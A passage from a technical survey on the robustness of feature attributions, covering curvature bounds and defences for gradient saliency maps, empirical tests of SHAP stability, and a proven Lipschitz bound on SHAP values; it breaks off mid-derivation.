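Dombrowski and colleagues explain the attack by considering all inputs for which the network gives the predicted class the same score. These inputs form a surface in the space of images, much as points of equal height form a contour line on a map. The gradient is perpendicular to this surface. An attack that holds the score fixed moves along the surface, so it can change the gradient's direction only where the surface curves.

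Their bound concerns the direction of the gradient, $n(x) = \nabla g(x)/\|\nabla g(x)\|$, where $g$ is now the score of the predicted class alone. The argument has four steps.

1. The principal curvatures at a point measure how fast $n$ turns per unit of distance along the surface. Let $\lambda_{\max}$ be the largest in absolute value anywhere in the neighbourhood.
2. Over a path from $p$ to $q$ within the surface, the total change in $n$ is at most $|\lambda_{\max}|$ times the path's length. The shortest such path gives the best bound, and its length is the geodesic distance $d_g(p, q)$.
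3. The curvatures equal the second derivatives of $g$ along the surface divided by the length of the gradient. If that length is at least $c$ throughout the neighbourhood, then $|\lambda_{\max}| \le \|H\|/c$, where $\|H\|$ is the largest norm of the Hessian there.
4. In a softplus network, $\|H\|$ is at most $\beta \tilde C$, where $\tilde C$ depends only on the weights.

Together these give

$$\|n(p) - n(q)\| \le |\lambda_{\max}|\, d_g(p, q) \le \beta\,\frac{\tilde C}{c}\, d_g(p, q).$$

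On a circle of radius 1, for example, the curvature is 1 everywhere. A quarter of the way round is a distance of 1.57, so the bound allows a change of 1.57. The actual change is 1.41, the distance between the tips of two perpendicular arrows of length 1 drawn from the same point.

The bound uses distance along the surface, whereas a perturbation budget limits the difference in pixels. Two images with very similar pixels can still be far apart along a strongly curved surface. The bound is also vacuous once its right-hand side reaches 2, because two vectors of length 1 can never differ by more than 2.

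### ReLU kinks and softplus

In a ReLU network, the surface consists of flat pieces that meet at kinks. The direction changes abruptly at a kink, so the curvature there is infinite and the bound rules nothing out. The formula gives the same result, because ReLU corresponds to the limit $\beta \to \infty$.

A kink needs at least two neurons. Take $g(x_1, x_2) = \max(0, x_1 + x_2) + \max(0, x_1 - x_2)$, a rescaled version of a toy network that Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, use for the same purpose. The points $(1, 0.99)$ and $(0.99, 1.01)$ lie on either side of a kink and have exactly the same output:

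| | At (1, 0.99) | At (0.99, 1.01) |
|---|---|---|
| Output with ReLU | 2 | 2 |
| Gradient with ReLU | (2, 0) | (1, 1) |
| The same, scaled to sum to 1 | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| Output with softplus, β = 10 | 2.064 | 2.060 |
| Gradient with softplus, β = 10 | (1.525, 0.475) | (1.450, 0.550) |
| The same, scaled to sum to 1 | (0.762, 0.238) | (0.725, 0.275) |

With ReLU, changing each feature by 0.02 or less turns a map that credits only the first feature into one that credits both features equally. With softplus, the same change barely affects the map.

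The running example shows how $\beta$ controls this. The slope of softplus is $1/(1 + e^{-\beta z})$, which changes by at most $\beta/4$ per unit of $z$. Between $A = (0.49, 0.49)$ and $B = (0.51, 0.51)$, $z$ rises from −0.02 to 0.02. Each component of the gradient jumps from 0 to 1 with ReLU, but moves only from 0.45 to 0.55 with softplus at $\beta = 10$.

For a single neuron with weights $w$, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, derive a bound on the whole gradient that becomes, for softplus,

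$$\|\nabla f(x') - \nabla f(x)\| \le \frac{\beta}{4}\,\|w\|^2\,\|x' - x\| .$$

Here $\|w\|^2 = 2$ and the distance from $A$ to $B$ is 0.0283, so at $\beta = 10$ the bound is 0.1414. For this one neuron the formula is a certificate, and it is almost exact, since the true change is 0.1410.

However, it certifies the softplus network, which is a different function from the ReLU network. The ReLU network outputs 0 at $A$ and 0.02 at $B$. The softplus network outputs 0.06 and 0.08 at $\beta = 10$, and 0.68 and 0.70 at $\beta = 1$. With a classification threshold of 0.1, the softplus network at $\beta = 1$ would give both points the opposite label from the ReLU network.

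In their 2020 paper, Dombrowski and colleagues also derive a bound for ReLU networks that avoids infinite curvature by counting kinks. If a path of constant output crosses $K$ kinks, the squared change in the gradient is at most $K P^2$, where $P$ is the product of the norms of all the weight matrices. This adds little in practice, because the gradient of a ReLU network is never longer than $P$. Two gradients therefore differ by at most $2P$, and the squared change is at most $4P^2$ whatever the path. Counting kinks gives a tighter bound only when the path crosses fewer than four, and in a network with thousands of neurons it can easily cross more.

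### Smoothing only the explanation

The simplest defence keeps the ReLU network for prediction but computes the explanation on a copy that uses softplus instead, usually with $\beta$ near 1. In 2019, Dombrowski and colleagues tested this on images they had already manipulated. As they lowered $\beta$ step by step, the original explanation reappeared for every method they tried. This suggests that the attack exploits very fine bends in the function and leaves its broader shape around the image mostly unchanged.

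SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image, had a similar effect. For a single neuron the two methods are equivalent, because averaging the ReLU gradient over a suitable bell-shaped noise distribution gives exactly a softplus gradient. In deeper networks their results are similar but not identical. SmoothGrad typically needs 10 to 50 passes through the network, while the softplus copy needs one.

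An attacker who knows about the smoothing can target the smoothed map. When Dombrowski and colleagues tried this, the attacks matched their targets much less closely, with perturbations about as visible as before or slightly more so. This is good evidence that smoothing makes the attack harder, but a stronger search might do better. Averaging over noise can also provide a guarantee, but only with a separate argument about how much the average can change.

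Smoothing also makes it less clear which network the map describes. Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, point out that smoothing a network after training means the maps explain a surrogate, and they measure the "explanation gap" between the surrogate's maps and those of the original network. The gap can be large. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026) put softplus into a trained ResNet-50 and tested it on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. The maps hardly changed under attack, but the network's accuracy fell from 77% to 10%, which is chance level.

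### Training networks with less curvature

The alternative is to train a network whose own gradient changes slowly. In a fully connected network with $L$ layers, let $w_l$ be the norm of layer $l$'s weight matrix, meaning the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Dombrowski and colleagues proved in 2020 that with softplus the norm of the Hessian, measured in the same way, satisfies

$$\|H\| \le \frac{\beta}{4}\sum_{m=1}^{L} (w_1 w_2 \cdots w_m)^2\, w_{m+1} \cdots w_L .$$

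The formula suggests two defences: weight decay, which penalises large weights during training, and training with softplus at a small $\beta$. Their third defence adds the Hessian norm itself to the training loss. They estimate the norm from random directions because computing it exactly would take one backward pass per pixel.

They tested all three on a small convolutional network for CIFAR-10. The table gives the correlation between the gradient maps of a test image before and after adding noise with a standard deviation of 2.5% of the pixel range:

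| Training | Accuracy | Correlation of maps |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU, no defence | 85.8% | 0.32 |
| ReLU, weight decay of 0.005 | 86.1% | 0.62 |
| Softplus, β = 1 | 85.6% | 0.61 |
| Softplus, β = 10, weak Hessian penalty | 85.7% | 0.73 |
| Softplus, β = 10, strong Hessian penalty | 80.1% | 0.94 |

Moderate settings roughly doubled the correlation with almost no loss of accuracy. With all three defences combined, the correlation also rose for other attribution methods, from 0.53 to 0.82 for integrated gradients and from 0.91 to 0.98 for layer-wise relevance propagation.

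Dombrowski and colleagues call the noisy images adversarial, but the noise was random and not chosen to change the map as much as possible. Experiments by Ghorbani and colleagues show that a deliberate search can change the map much more.

The theorem does not fill this gap, because its bound grows too quickly with depth. In a network with six layers whose weight matrices each have norm 5, the last term of the sum alone exceeds 600 million at $\beta = 10$. The CIFAR-10 network also has six layers of weights, but its estimated Hessian norm was only about 504 with $\beta = 10$ and no other defence. That estimate is not a certificate either, because it describes the curvature at the images themselves and not everywhere around them.

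A small $\beta$ does not guarantee anything by itself, because exactly the same function can be obtained at a different $\beta$ by multiplying the first layer's weights by a constant, dividing the last layer's by the same constant and adjusting the biases. Dombrowski and colleagues found that ordinary training does not lead to such solutions, but a guarantee would have to take the weights into account.

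*Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* penalises the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian and tests the result against the 2019 attack, using ResNet-20 networks on CIFAR-10 and budgets from 2 to 16. Averaged over the budgets, the 20 highest-scoring pixels before and after the attack overlapped by about 16% with normal training, 27% with the penalty, and 35% with ordinary adversarial training, which teaches a network to keep its predictions on perturbed images. Measured by cosine distance, the penalty did better than adversarial training.

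The theory behind the penalty relies on a first-order approximation around each training image, which can miss a nearby kink. For ReLU networks, the method uses the Hessian of the training loss, built from the gradients of the class scores. At point $A$ of the two-feature network, the class-score gradient is zero, so the penalty would also be zero despite the nearby kink.

Small curvature may also be the wrong target if users look only at the top features. In *Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2022) show two perturbed maps of one image. The map that is numerically closer to the original keeps only 36% of the top 50 pixels, while the other keeps 92%. Since near-ties are easy to reorder, Chen and colleagues also train the network to widen the gap between the top features and the rest. Their stability measure averages over a neighbourhood, so it can be high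 even if one bad perturbation exists.

### Adversarial training on attributions

*Robust Attribution Regularization* builds the attack into the training. For each training image $x$ with label $y$, one version minimises

$$\ell(x, y) + \lambda \max_{\|x' - x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \bigl\|\mathrm{IG}(x, x')\bigr\|_1 ,$$

where $\ell$ is the usual training loss and $\mathrm{IG}(x, x')$ attributes the change in that loss between $x$ and $x'$ to the individual pixels. The sum of these attributions can be zero even when individual pixels have large scores of opposite sign. Taking absolute values stops them from cancelling. *Exploiting the Relationship Between Kendall's Rank Correlation and Cosine Similarity* (2022) instead rewards a small angle between the integrated gradients of the original and the perturbed image.

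On a dataset of flower photographs, the top-1,000 overlap under attack rose from 8% with normal training to 66% with the best version of the method, while accuracy fell from 87% to 82%. Adversarial training on predictions alone already reached 56%, so most of the gain did not require attacking the attributions. The method can also fail to train well. On CIFAR-10, *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* found that it produced the most stable maps, with an average overlap of 85%, but the network classified only 49.5% of its training images correctly.

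The maximum in this objective would give a guarantee if it could be computed exactly. In practice, training finds $x'$ by gradient steps, so it minimises only a lower bound on the worst case. *Robust Attribution Regularization* also reports that the attribution term was still 10 to 20 on handwritten digits when training stopped, while the ordinary loss was about 1. Training with certified bounds replaces this search with an upper bound on the worst case.

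### Evaluations from 2026

The Imagenette comparison by Mehrpanah and colleagues tests several defences with the same worst-case search. It measures the distance between the two maps after scaling each to length 1, so that 0 means no change in direction, and subtracts a penalty if the outputs differ. For ResNet-50 the average was 0.61 without any defence, equivalent to an angle of about 35 degrees if the outputs stay equal. The main results were:

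| Training of ResNet-50 | Accuracy | Sensitivity of the gradient map |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 77% | 0.61 |
| Softplus during training | 75% | 0.10 |
| Penalty on the input gradient | 84% | 0.11 |
| Adversarial training on predictions | 78% | 0.21 |
| Large learning rate | 83% | 0.10 |

The large learning rate in the last row is the most useful option in practice, because it did as well as softplus without slowing training, while the gradient penalty made training about four times slower. Large steps tend to steer training away from sharply curved solutions, and Mehrpanah and colleagues argue that this also reduces curvature with respect to the input. A vision transformer had less room to improve because its sensitivity started at only 0.11. The improvements often did not extend to maps built from a transformer's attention weights. All these figures come from a search, so the true worst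 cases may be higher.

Bhusal and colleagues found that adversarial training on predictions concentrated the maps on fewer pixels and made them steadier under random noise, but also made them change more relative to the change in the network's outputs. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, this ratio rose from 11.0 to 13.1 for the gradient. Blurring the network's internal feature maps during training brought it down to 11.8, but on CIFAR-10 the blur made almost no difference. Part of the rise may come from the measure, because adversarial training makes the outputs change less, and a smaller denominator raises the ratio even if the maps are no less stable. A clearer drawback is the loss of accuracy on Imagenette, where accuracy fell from 96% to 71% with adversarial training, and to 67% with the blur as well.

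## Tests of SHAP values under changed inputs

Attacks on gradient-based attributions use derivatives of the scores to choose input changes, but standard SHAP software does not provide these derivatives, and tree models have no useful gradients. Researchers therefore mostly test SHAP by changing the input, running the explainer again and comparing the two sets of scores.

### Local Lipschitz ratios

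Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, measured how far an attribution moves relative to the input. For each input $x$, they searched a small neighbourhood for the largest ratio

$$\hat L(x) = \max_{\|x' - x\| \le \varepsilon} \frac{\|\phi(x') - \phi(x)\|_2}{\|x' - x\|_2} .$$

The study compared SHAP with four gradient-based methods and with LIME and occlusion, which both query the model on altered inputs. LIME fits a simple linear model to the outputs for many altered copies of the input and uses that model's coefficients as scores. Occlusion covers one part of an image at a time and records how much the output changes.

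Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola found that, on a toy dataset, LIME and SHAP explanations were stable for a linear classifier but varied considerably between neighbouring points for a small neural network. On tabular data, they found pairs of nearly identical inputs to a random forest with clearly different LIME and SHAP scores. On handwritten digits, random noise that barely changed the predicted probability changed several explanations, especially those of LIME and occlusion. They concluded that methods which query the model on altered inputs are less stable than gradient-based ones. Their most striking example, a photograph whose predicted probability of "bull mastiff" moved only from 0.7308 to 0.7307, shows a change in a gradient map rather than in SHAP values.

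The search allowed only 40 evaluations for SHAP and LIME, against 200 for the other methods, because each explanation took longer to compute. A shorter search tends to find a smaller maximum, so the result may understate the instability of SHAP. Random error in the scores makes SHAP look less stable than it is. If error alone changes the SHAP vector by 0.01 and the two inputs are 0.001 apart, the ratio of output change to input change is 10 even if the true SHAP values are identical.

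Later comparisons rank SHAP above LIME for stability. In *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models* (2021), SHAP had the lowest local Lipschitz ratios of three methods on logistic regression and naive Bayes, although a different method ranked first on a measure based on the top five features. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) finds that, on random forests and support vector machines, SHAP's feature rankings are generally more stable than LIME's.

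### Three causes of a change in SHAP values

One possible cause is a changed prediction. With a fixed background set, the SHAP values and a constant sum to the output, so the changes in the scores must satisfy

$$\sum_i \bigl(\phi_i(x') - \phi_i(x)\bigr) = f(x') - f(x).$$

If a loan model's score rises by 1.5, the SHAP values must rise by 1.5 in total, so an unchanged attribution would be wrong. Keeping the label fixed does not prevent such a large change in score, because the score can move a lot without crossing the decision threshold.

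The model can also respond differently to inputs with some features replaced, even when its prediction is exactly the same. Consider a decision tree that outputs 1 if $x_1 > 0.5$, outputs 1 if $x_1 \le 0.5$ but $x_2 > 0.5$, and otherwise outputs 0. With baseline $(0, 0)$, two nearby inputs give:

| Coalition | Output for (1, 0.49) | Output for (1, 0.51) |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| feature 1 | 1 | 1 |
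| feature 2 | 0 | 1 |
| both | 1 | 1 |
| SHAP values | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) |

The prediction is 1 for both inputs and the calculation is exact, yet half the credit moves from one feature to the other. This change is correct, because at 0.51 the second feature would be enough on its own. Both inputs reach the same leaf without using the split on $x_2$, so that split affects the SHAP values only through the coalitions. The gradient is zero at both points, so SHAP can jump where the gradient does not. The Lipschitz ratio is about 35, and it would be about 3,500 for two inputs 0.0002 apart on either side of the split. High ratios for a random forest may therefore reflect jumps in the forest's output.

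The estimation procedure may also cause SHAP values to differ between the original and changed inputs. Most software uses a random sample of coalitions, a random background set or both, so two runs on the same input can give different scores. Exact computation removes the error from sampling coalitions. Otherwise, a test can use the same samples for both inputs, or measure how much the scores vary when the input stays the same.

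### How much SHAP varies when the input stays the same

In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) kept the model and the input fixed and computed SHAP values five times, each with a new background sample of 100 training examples. They used four tabular datasets and five types of model. To judge whether two rankings differed substantially, they compared the difference with the difference between random perturbations of a common ranking.

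On Give Me Some Credit, a dataset of borrowers with ten features, a transformer model's top three features differed by more than the random reference in 49% of pairs of runs, and the leading feature differed in 42.9%. The Euclidean distances between the same explanations were small, and almost none exceeded the random reference for distance. The top features' scores were apparently close enough for small errors to reorder them. Results were much steadier on two smaller datasets, German Credit and Diabetes, where the usual leading feature came first in about 96–97% of runs.

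The variation on Give Me Some Credit comes from the background samples, each of which defines a slightly different value function. It does not come from sampling coalitions, because ten features give $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ coalitions and the version called Kernel SHAP had enough evaluations to cover them all. The variation is still sampling error for someone who wants SHAP values relative to the whole training set.

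A perturbation test that draws a new background for each explanation would also pick up variation caused by the change of background. In such a test on Give Me Some Credit with the transformer, the leading feature would differ in roughly four out of ten comparisons even if the input were unchanged.

Repeated runs can agree with each other and still differ from results based on the full training set. Hwang and colleagues also replaced the random background with cluster centres, which made repeated runs much more consistent. But on Give Me Some Credit, the resulting top-three feature sets differed from those based on the full training set by more than the random reference in 78% to 90% of comparisons, depending on the model.

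### SAFARI: worst cases and probabilities

*SAFARI* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) presents two searches that need only the network's outputs and the attribution maps. Both count a change in the map as a failure only if the label stays the same.

The worst-case search is a genetic algorithm. It starts with many perturbed copies of an image, combines and randomly alters them, and favours copies whose attribution maps correlate least with the original map. A copy that changes the label gets a negative score, so the search tends to discard it. With 500,000 samples each, this algorithm found local Lipschitz ratios 5 to 18 times as high as random sampling did, so random sampling is a poor way to estimate the worst case.

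The probabilistic search estimates the share of images in the perturbation set that keep their label but have a map whose correlation with the original image's map is below 0.4. When such images are very rare, random sampling may never find one. Subset simulation instead uses a series of increasingly strict thresholds and estimates the chance that an image passes each one given that it passed the one before. For example, five steps with a one-in-ten chance each give an overall probability of one in 100,000.

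On all three image datasets, the worst-case search found SHAP maps with almost no correlation with the original. The estimated probability of a correlation below 0.4 was about 70% on handwritten digits, 2% on CIFAR-10 and 1% on CelebA, a set of face photographs. Raising the number of samples per explanation from 50 to 500 made little difference. Huang and colleagues conclude that noise in the input easily fools LIME and SHAP even when the explanations are precise.

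A control experiment on LIME casts doubt on that conclusion. Both methods first divided each image into about 40 segments and then scored segments instead of pixels. Small changes to the pixels also changed the segments, so the two explanations were scoring different features. Huang and colleagues repeated the LIME test with the original segments held fixed:

| Dataset | Lowest correlation found, new segments | Lowest correlation found, fixed segments | Probability of correlation below 0.4, new segments | Probability of correlation below 0.4, fixed segments |
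|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.00007 | 0.36 | 69% | about 10⁻¹⁵ |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.0001 | 0.0004 | 2.3% | below 10⁻⁴³ |
| CelebA | 0.00001 | 0.35 | 1.7% | below 10⁻⁴³ |

With fixed segments, failures under random perturbations almost disappeared. A deliberate search still found perturbations that destroyed the correlation on CIFAR-10, so segmentation does not explain all the failures. SHAP used the same kind of segmentation, which probably inflated its figures too, but Huang and colleagues report no fixed-segment test for SHAP. Without that test, the 70% for handwritten digits is weak evidence of how the network's SHAP values respond to a changed input.

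They also searched for the opposite failure, images that get a different label but keep nearly the same explanation. For SHAP, the maps of such images had correlations of at least 0.95 with the original maps, so an analyst could not rely on them to reveal the changed decision.

### Counterfactuals that change the prediction

Tabular data needs no segmentation, because every input has the same features. Käsbohrer, Mair and Jiang (2026), in *Assessing Explanation Fragility of SHAP using Counterfactuals*, compare the SHAP values of an input with those of nearby counterfactuals, which are similar inputs that get a different prediction. They generate the counterfactuals with DiCE, which balances closeness to the original input against diversity and feasibility (*Trustworthy AI in Digital Health*, 2026). They run DiCE with several random seeds, remove duplicates and keep the nearest counterfactuals.

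Käsbohrer and colleagues apply this procedure to logistic regression, a neural network and several kinds of tree model on four datasets common in fairness research. They use the same background for all explanations of a model, which prevents the kind of variation that Hwang and colleagues measured. The explanations are for the model's raw score, or logit, rather than its probability. They conclude that small, realistic changes to an input can cause large shifts in the attribution scores.

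Such shifts are not necessarily a fault, since counterfactuals change the prediction by design. Suppose a logistic regression rejects an applicant with a logit of −0.3, and a counterfactual with a higher income gets +0.2. The logit is linear in the features, so the SHAP value of income rises by exactly 0.5, which accounts for the whole change in the logit, and the others stay the same. Shifts in the SHAP values of unchanged features would be more informative. A linear model cannot produce them, so they would show that the effect of one feature depends on another.

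The study also compares how stable explanations are across demographic groups. If members of one group are further from the decision boundary, their counterfactuals need larger changes, and their SHAP values will usually shift more. Käsbohrer and colleagues therefore report distances to the boundary alongside the shifts.

### Exact SHAP values for security classifiers

Rajhans and Khawarey (2026), in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, used four datasets to test classifiers that detect phishing websites and malicious network traffic. For the tree models, random forests and XGBoost, they used TreeSHAP, which computes exact Shapley values for a given background dataset, so sampling error cannot explain changes in these models' SHAP values. They also tested a neural network on two of the datasets, using Kernel SHAP, which estimates Shapley values by sampling.

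The attacks are designed to cause misclassification, and the change in SHAP values is a by-product. Each feature can change by up to 0.3 standard deviations. The ZOO attack estimates gradients by changing one feature at a time and observing the output. This fails on XGBoost, whose output is constant between splits. On the phishing data, accuracy under ZOO averaged 98.0% over all perturbation sizes, compared with 98.1% without an attack. Square Attack, which makes random changes and keeps those that help, lowered this average to 36%.

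The SHAP values changed even under the failed attack. TreeSHAP uses only which side of each split the input's features fall on, so any change in the SHAP values means that the perturbation crossed at least one split. This may be the same effect as in the small decision tree above, where the SHAP values changed but the prediction did not. But Rajhans and Khawarey report accuracy, not the change in the model's score, and the score can change without changing the label. If a log-odds score falls from 6 to 3, the predicted probability drops only from 99.8% to 95.3%, so the label stays the same, but the SHAP values must fall by 3 in total.

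The size of the changes is also hard to judge from their main measure, the Explainability Stability Index. Let $\bar D(\varepsilon)$ be the average absolute change in a SHAP value at perturbation size $\varepsilon$. The index is

$$\mathrm{ESI} = 1 - \frac{1}{\varepsilon_{\max}} \int_0^{\varepsilon_{\max}} \frac{\bar D(\varepsilon)}{\bar D(\varepsilon_{\max})}\, d\varepsilon .$$

Because the index is divided by the final change, it does not measure how large the changes are. If the average change jumps to 0.001 at the smallest perturbation and stays there, the index is close to 0, which looks very unstable. If it grows steadily from 0 to 10, the index is 0.5. With the study's ten perturbation sizes and the trapezoidal rule, an immediate jump to the final level gives 0.056, which is exactly the value for XGBoost under ZOO on HIKARI-2021, a dataset of encrypted traffic. That value is consistent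 with changes that appear immediately, but it does not show that they are large.

Rajhans and Khawarey acknowledge that the index is relative. Under ZOO, XGBoost scored lower than the random forest on all four datasets, for example 0.111 against 0.287 on phishing. Under Square Attack, XGBoost scored higher on HIKARI-2021, even though its absolute changes were about ten times as large. The absolute changes are not directly comparable either, because TreeSHAP explained log-odds for XGBoost and probabilities for the random forest. When the test was run with five random seeds, the random forest scored higher in all five runs on one dataset but in only three on another. The evidence that XGBoost's explanations are less stable than the random forest's is therefore weak.

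For the neural network, larger perturbations changed the SHAP values more, and the changes were largest for features with large gradients. Sampling error alone would not produce this pattern, but changes in the predictions would, and the attacks changed many predictions.

### Black-box attacks on image explanations

An attacker can also manipulate image explanations without access to a network's internals. Tamam, Lapid and Sipper (2023) introduce AttaXAI in *Foiling Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, an algorithm that uses only the output logits and the explanation map. It repeatedly tries small changes to the image and moves towards those that make the map look more like a chosen target. They report success against four pre-trained networks on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, with little effect on the output.

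*eXIAA* replaces the repeated search with a single step. It takes an image from the runner-up class, selects the pixels with the highest positive attributions and blends them into the original image with a weight between 3% and 15%. On ResNet-18 and a vision transformer, this changed the explanations more than random noise of comparable strength did, and the effect was larger on the transformer.

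The attribution methods in that experiment were the simple gradient, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT SHAP. DeepLIFT SHAP approximates Shapley values by averaging DeepLIFT scores over several baselines, without evaluating the model on coalitions. A change in its map could therefore come from the approximation, even if the true Shapley values barely change.

The attack is also designed to push the prediction towards the runner-up class while keeping the change in probability small. Its measure, the total absolute change in the scores divided by the total of the original scores, can overstate how much the map changes. If every score doubled, the measure would be 100%, although the map would look identical after rescaling.

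Williams, Schrouff and Goetz (2025), in *An Evolutionary Algorithm for Black-Box Adversarial Attack Against Explainable Methods*, place semi-transparent coloured circles on the image and improve them with an evolutionary search. Each circle is described by a few numbers, so the search adjusts far fewer values than one that changes every pixel. They report better results than earlier attacks, on both medical and natural images. They designed the circles partly because attacks on individual pixels struggle to change the coarse maps produced by methods such as Grad-CAM and LIME. Like SHAP, LIME queries the model on altered inputs, but it computes a different quantity, so success against LIME does not establish that SHAP is equally vulnerable.

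### Comparison with the evidence against gradients

The studies differ in which of the three causes they can exclude:

| Study | Attributions tested | Was the prediction held fixed? | Could the estimation procedure explain the change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola | SHAP, LIME, occlusion, four gradient-based methods | No, though many changes were small | Yes, for SHAP and LIME |
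| Huang and colleagues | SHAP, LIME, gradient-based methods | Label only | Yes, especially through segmentation |
| Hwang and colleagues | Sampled SHAP | Yes, the input did not change | Yes, by design |
| Käsbohrer and colleagues | SHAP on logits | No, it changed by design | Less likely, as the background was shared |
| Rajhans and Khawarey | Exact TreeSHAP, sampled Kernel SHAP | No, though it rarely changed for XGBoost under ZOO | No, for the tree models |
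| *eXIAA* | Gradient, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT SHAP | Approximately | Possibly, for DeepLIFT SHAP |

None of these tests holds the model's score fixed, computes SHAP values exactly and then searches for the largest change. The evidence that gradient attributions are not robust is stronger on all three points. Gradients involve no sampling error, and Dombrowski and colleagues changed inputs so that the attribution maps matched chosen targets while the outputs stayed almost constant. Neither a noisy estimator nor a changed prediction plausibly explains that result.

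Part of the difference is due to computing time. Huang and colleagues needed 0.02 seconds to compute and compare 1,000 gradient-times-input maps for handwritten digits, and 26 seconds to do the same with SHAP. On CelebA the times were 0.06 and 693 seconds. A search that is routine for gradients can therefore be impractical for SHAP, so a weaker attack on SHAP may simply reflect a smaller search.

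*Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions* (2022) also gives a theoretical reason to expect smaller changes in SHAP values, proving that they cannot change quickly where the model's output changes slowly. The proof gives little reason to expect this for tree models, because their outputs change in sudden steps.

There is strong evidence that sampled SHAP rankings can be unreliable, at least for some models and datasets, because Hwang and colleagues found large differences without changing the input. There is much weaker evidence that exact SHAP values often change substantially while the prediction stays the same. The small decision tree proves that this can happen, but doesn't show how often it does in trained models. Tree models would be a good place to measure this because TreeSHAP is exact and fast. Rajhans and Khawarey note that their attacks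 do not necessarily maximise the change in SHAP values. A search that maximised this change while keeping the model's log-odds nearly constant would measure the effect directly.

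## A worst-case bound on how far SHAP values can move

A test reveals only the changes that it happens to find, so none of the experiments in the previous section limits how far SHAP values could move. Lin and colleagues proved such a limit for exact SHAP values. Suppose the model is Lipschitz continuous with constant $L$, so that $|f(x) - f(x')| \le L\,\|x - x'\|$ for every pair of inputs. With baseline or marginal removal, the SHAP values then satisfy

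$$\|\phi(x) - \phi(x')\| \le 2\sqrt{d}\;L\;\|x - x'\| ,$$

where $d$ is the number of features and all distances are Euclidean. If each feature may change by up to $\varepsilon$, the distance between the inputs can reach $\sqrt{d}\,\varepsilon$, and the limit becomes $2dL\varepsilon$. The theorem does not require the label to stay the same, so it covers every input in the perturbation set.

### From the model to the coalitions

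SHAP values depend on the model only through its outputs for coalitions, so the proof first bounds how much those outputs can change. With baseline removal, the inputs $x$ and $x'$ become $(x_S; b_{\bar S})$ and $(x'_S; b_{\bar S})$. These have the same values for the removed features, so they are at most as far apart as $x$ and $x'$, and the model's outputs on them differ by at most $L\,\|x - x'\|$. With marginal removal, the same bound holds for each background example and therefore for the average over them.

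The argument requires the same replacement values for both inputs. If each explanation draws its own, the bound gains an error term that does not shrink as $x'$ approaches $x$. Lin and colleagues show that $2B^2\ln(2/p)/\eta^2$ samples are enough to estimate the output for one coalition to within $\eta$ of its true value with probability $1 - p$, where $B$ is the largest absolute value the model can output. For a model that outputs probabilities, $B = 1$, and 250 samples guarantee only that the estimate is within 0.17 of the true value with 95% probability. A fixed background set avoids this error term because the average over fixed examples satisfies the Lipschitz condition exactly.

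### From the coalitions to the scores

Write $v_x(S)$ for the output for coalition $S$ at input $x$, and $w_S$ for the Shapley weight of $S$. The score of feature $i$ is a weighted sum of differences $v_x(S \cup \{i\}) - v_x(S)$, so

$$|\phi_i(x) - \phi_i(x')| \le \sum_S w_S\Bigl(|v_x(S \cup \{i\}) - v_{x'}(S \cup \{i\})| + |v_x(S) - v_{x'}(S)|\Bigr) \le 2L\,\|x - x'\| .$$

The last step holds because the weights add up to 1. The factor of 2 allows for the worst case, in which the output with feature $i$ rises while the output without it falls. If all $d$ scores change by this much, the SHAP vector moves $\sqrt{d}$ times as far, which gives the theorem.

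*Dynamic Shapley Computation* (2026) uses the same argument for Shapley values that divide credit among training examples, but bounds each score separately, without the $\sqrt{d}$ factor. For feature attributions, a per-score bound is more useful when only the ranking matters, because two scores that can each move by at most $2L\,\|x - x'\|$ cannot swap places if the gap between them exceeds $4L\,\|x - x'\|$.

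The same proof gives a factor of $2\sqrt{d}$ for any method that averages the effect of adding a feature, with weights that add up to 1. This includes occlusion and the Banzhaf value, which weights all coalitions equally, so the theorem gives no reason to prefer SHAP to either of them.

When SHAP scores groups of features, such as patches of an image, $d$ is the number of groups. Dividing a 28-by-28-pixel image of a handwritten digit into 49 square patches reduces the factor from 56 to 14. The theorem applies only if both inputs use the same groups, so it does not cover Huang and colleagues' tests of SHAP, in which changing an image could also change its segments.

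Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) point out in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* that there is also a lower bound on how far SHAP values move. The changes in the SHAP values add up to the change in the output, so SHAP values can be stable only where the model is. If the output changes by $c$, the SHAP vector must move by at least $c/\sqrt{d}$. If $L$ is the model's smallest Lipschitz constant, the SHAP vector's Lipschitz constant therefore lies between $L/\sqrt{d}$ and $2\sqrt{d}\,L$. With eleven features, the upper bound is 22 times the lower bound.

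The lower limit offers some protection against an attacker who wants to change the prediction without changing the explanation, but not much when $d$ is large. *EnsembleSHAP* (Wang and Jia, 2026) gives a guarantee against this kind of attack, though for a different Shapley-like score and only for classifiers that take a vote over random subsets of the features.

### Conditional removal and dependent features

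With conditional removal, the replacement values depend on the features still present, so a change in $x$ changes both the input to the model and the distribution of the replacements. Lin and colleagues measure the second change by the total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. They assume this distance is at most $M\,\|x_S - x'_S\|$ for some constant $M$ (not the worst-case change $M$ defined earlier). The output for each coalition then has Lipschitz constant $L + 2BM$, which replaces $L$ in the theorem. The factor is $2B$ because the model could output $-B$ on the replacements that became rarer and $B$ on those that became more common.

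If the features are independent, the replacements do not depend on $x$ at all, and $M = 0$. For features with a joint Gaussian distribution with covariance matrix $\Sigma$, Lin and colleagues derive

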